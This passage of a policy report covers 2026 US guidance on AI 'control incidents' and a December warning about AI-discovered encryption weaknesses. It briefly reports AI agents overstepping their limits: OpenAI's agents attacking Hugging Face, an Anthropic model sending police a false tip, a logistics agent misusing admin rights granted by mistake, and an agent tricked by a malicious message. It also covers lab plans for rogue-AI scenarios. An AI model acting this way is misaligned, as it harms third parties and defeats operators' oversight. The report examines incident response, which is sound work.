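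The guidance's definitions are newer. The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The guidance also defines a *near-miss* as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. If a developer recorded near-misses in a standard form, analysts could count them.

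The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked NIST to add AI to existing doctrine on incident response, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, two months before the attack. More than 400 people took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Some warned that agents could fail faster than people could react. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that a task group of NIST's industry consortium commented on the guidance.

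The guides, the instruction and the workshop all came before July. The choice of subject is the part most likely to have come from the attack. NIST is planning a broader update of its incident guide to cover attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunctions, but it addressed agents that misbehave during training and testing in a separate document, which it released first. An official could settle this by saying when NIST decided to write that document. If it decided in May, the attack may have affected only how quickly NIST wrote it.

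The Mitiga executive complains that the guidance is written for AI developers and leaves out victims. Hugging Face was not training or testing an agent when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so it falls outside the guidance's main audience. The executive also objects that, under the guidance, an agent tricked by a malicious message counts as "instructed", which excludes the case from the definition of a control incident. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so the executive has an interest in making these objections, but both follow from the text of the guidance.

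The article's most useful figures are about delays in detecting and reporting incidents. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach. Advance plans and rapid analysis are both useless until somebody detects the incident, so monitoring and notification practices would help both, if developers follow them.

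In the port emergency, the logistics firm had deployed an agent but was not training one, so the guidance's practices "may" apply to it. The agent used administrator rights that the firm had granted by mistake, and National Law Review lists exploiting a human error among the guidance's examples of a control incident. An official could therefore quickly classify the case as a control incident, but she could not make the firm follow the practices, because all of them are voluntary.

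| Decision | What it rested on | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July: Illinois enacts SB 315 | Earlier text | Documented trace: the signature came before the attack |
| By 9 September: California's legislature passes SB 813 and AB 1405 | Earlier text (bills of February 2025) | Documented trace; the attack's effect on the votes is unknown |
| 29 September: the Accord's controls, auditors and board committees | Perhaps earlier text (financial law or AI audit proposals) | Resemblance only |
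| 4 October: Super Intelligence Force | Unknown | Unknown |
| 16 October: guidance on incidents | Earlier text and prior institutions | Documented trace; use of the August reports is unknown |

### Private plans at AI companies

In October, AI companies were reportedly writing contingency plans. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays an Axios story, describes leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. It also reports that many in the industry expect a major incident within six to twelve months.

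This is evidence that people wrote plans after an alarm, which is common, but not that a plan helped during one. Because the plans are private, outsiders can't check whether two companies expect the same agency to do the same job, or whether the agency knows. Mengesha's public registry is meant to expose such conflicts. After an incident, a company may also say that its plan worked, and the public will have no earlier copy to compare with what the company did.

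### The encryption warning of 2 December

When the last alarm of the year came, governments had been preparing a remedy for more than a decade. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. The agencies did not name the affected systems. In a joint statement, they judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

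The NSA separately told owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies supported the advice the same day. A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

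Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. Both companies had told the government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported the story on 5 December.

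### Why a remedy was ready

Much of today's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for instance, but recovering them from the product is not. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could reverse these calculations quickly. No such computer exists yet, but agencies started early because replacing the world's encryption takes so long.

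In 2015 the NSA published guidance on preparing for quantum computers and encouraged work on new algorithms, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. The following year NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit candidates. It accepted 69 for the first round and let people try to break them. In 2022 researchers using ordinary computers broke two candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, that had survived years of scrutiny. NIST chose its first four winners that July and issued the final standards in August 2024.

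Two months after NIST made its choice, and before the final versions were out, NSA (2022) announced CNSA 2.0, the list of algorithms it would require on classified and military networks. Federal News Network's *NSA releases ‘post-quantum’ guidance for national security system owners, operators and vendors* reports that the most urgent applications were to use only listed algorithms by 2030. In NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), three agencies advised other organisations on how to prepare. Conference slides from March by Stern (2026) match each listed algorithm to a NIST standard and predict no major changes to the list.

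In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move. Their most important systems have earlier deadlines of 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for digital signatures. In its brief on the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explains the danger in terms of quantum computers. It is unclear whether the White House knew in June about the AI companies' discoveries, since the companies say only that they made them in recent months.

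The planners expected a quantum computer to break the old encryption, but the alarm came from AI models that found flaws in its mathematics. The new standards were still a remedy because they rest on other mathematical problems, which don't share the flaws. The plan also helped because it addressed the failure of old encryption, whatever the cause. The same was true of the spike protein research.

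The public contest also prepared people to accept the standards, much as Kingdon's "softening up" does for a bill. The agencies, software companies and universities that would have to adopt the standards had watched people with strong incentives to find flaws try for years and fail. None of the draft treaties or emergency clauses written for an AI crisis has been tested this way.

### What the standards left to quick analysis

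Somebody still had to discover the flaws and assess how serious they were. The agencies and companies made that assessment together, and without it an official reading the standards would not have known whether to act within a week or a decade. The official also could not have told from the standards whether they were safe from the same models. NIST (2026) addressed this on 3 December, when it reported that it had assessed recent research by Anthropic and was still confident in the standards.

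That research caused a good deal of confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on *structured lattices*, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which the two main post-quantum standards depend. The attack needs a quantum computer and falls far short of breaking either standard. The government issued its warning two days later, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether it referred to the same work. OpenAI and Anthropic explained on 5 December that it did not. An analyst writing a memo on the night of 2 December could reasonably have linked the two, and might then have advised officials to distrust the standards they were being told to adopt.

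Anthropic had shown the lattice results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers, before publishing them. After publication, other specialists could check the papers. Nobody can check the weaknesses behind the government's warning in the same way, because the methods are secret. There are good reasons for the secrecy, but it leaves the public with only the agencies' and companies' word that the threat isn't immediate.

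Officials also had to set priorities. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the NSA's requests, which include an inventory of where each system uses vulnerable encryption and early attention to firmware, the built-in software that may be impossible to update after purchase. Systems that can't be fixed at once should be isolated and monitored, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of older algorithms as a possible stopgap where an upgrade has to wait.

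The agencies had already recommended an inventory in 2023, and their need to ask again suggests many organisations hadn't finished one or hadn't begun. Good standards had been available for more than two years, but it was difficult to get people to install them. An alarm can make installing them a priority. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, but they are young companies, and a ministry with thirty-year-old equipment won't be able to do the same.

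The date matters because spies can copy encrypted files today and read them once they can break the encryption. Upgrading later does not protect the stolen copies. The cryptographer Michele Mosca pointed out that data is at risk if the years it must stay secret, plus the years needed to replace the encryption, exceed the years until somebody can break it. A hospital that must protect its records for ten years and needs five to upgrade is safe only if the old encryption lasts another 15 years.

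The first two numbers are for planners to work out. The third is a forecast, and the deadlines of 2030 to 2035 are based largely on guesses about quantum computers. NIST now wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is improving so quickly. If AI cut the hospital's 15 years to eight, records stolen today would become readable two years too soon, even if the hospital upgraded instantly.

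Under this report's coding, the December advice took its remedy from earlier text and based its timing on later analysis, and officials' own statements document both. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* confirms that the joint statement built on the June order. The case is unusually well documented because nobody involved had a reason to hide the use of a standard that the government wants everyone to adopt.

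The remedy carries its own risk because both main standards depend on structured lattices, in which Anthropic now has less long-term confidence. CNSA 2.0 includes two methods for signing software and firmware that don't use lattices, but it has no such alternative for general key exchange. The NSA therefore wants new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power to run a different algorithm later.
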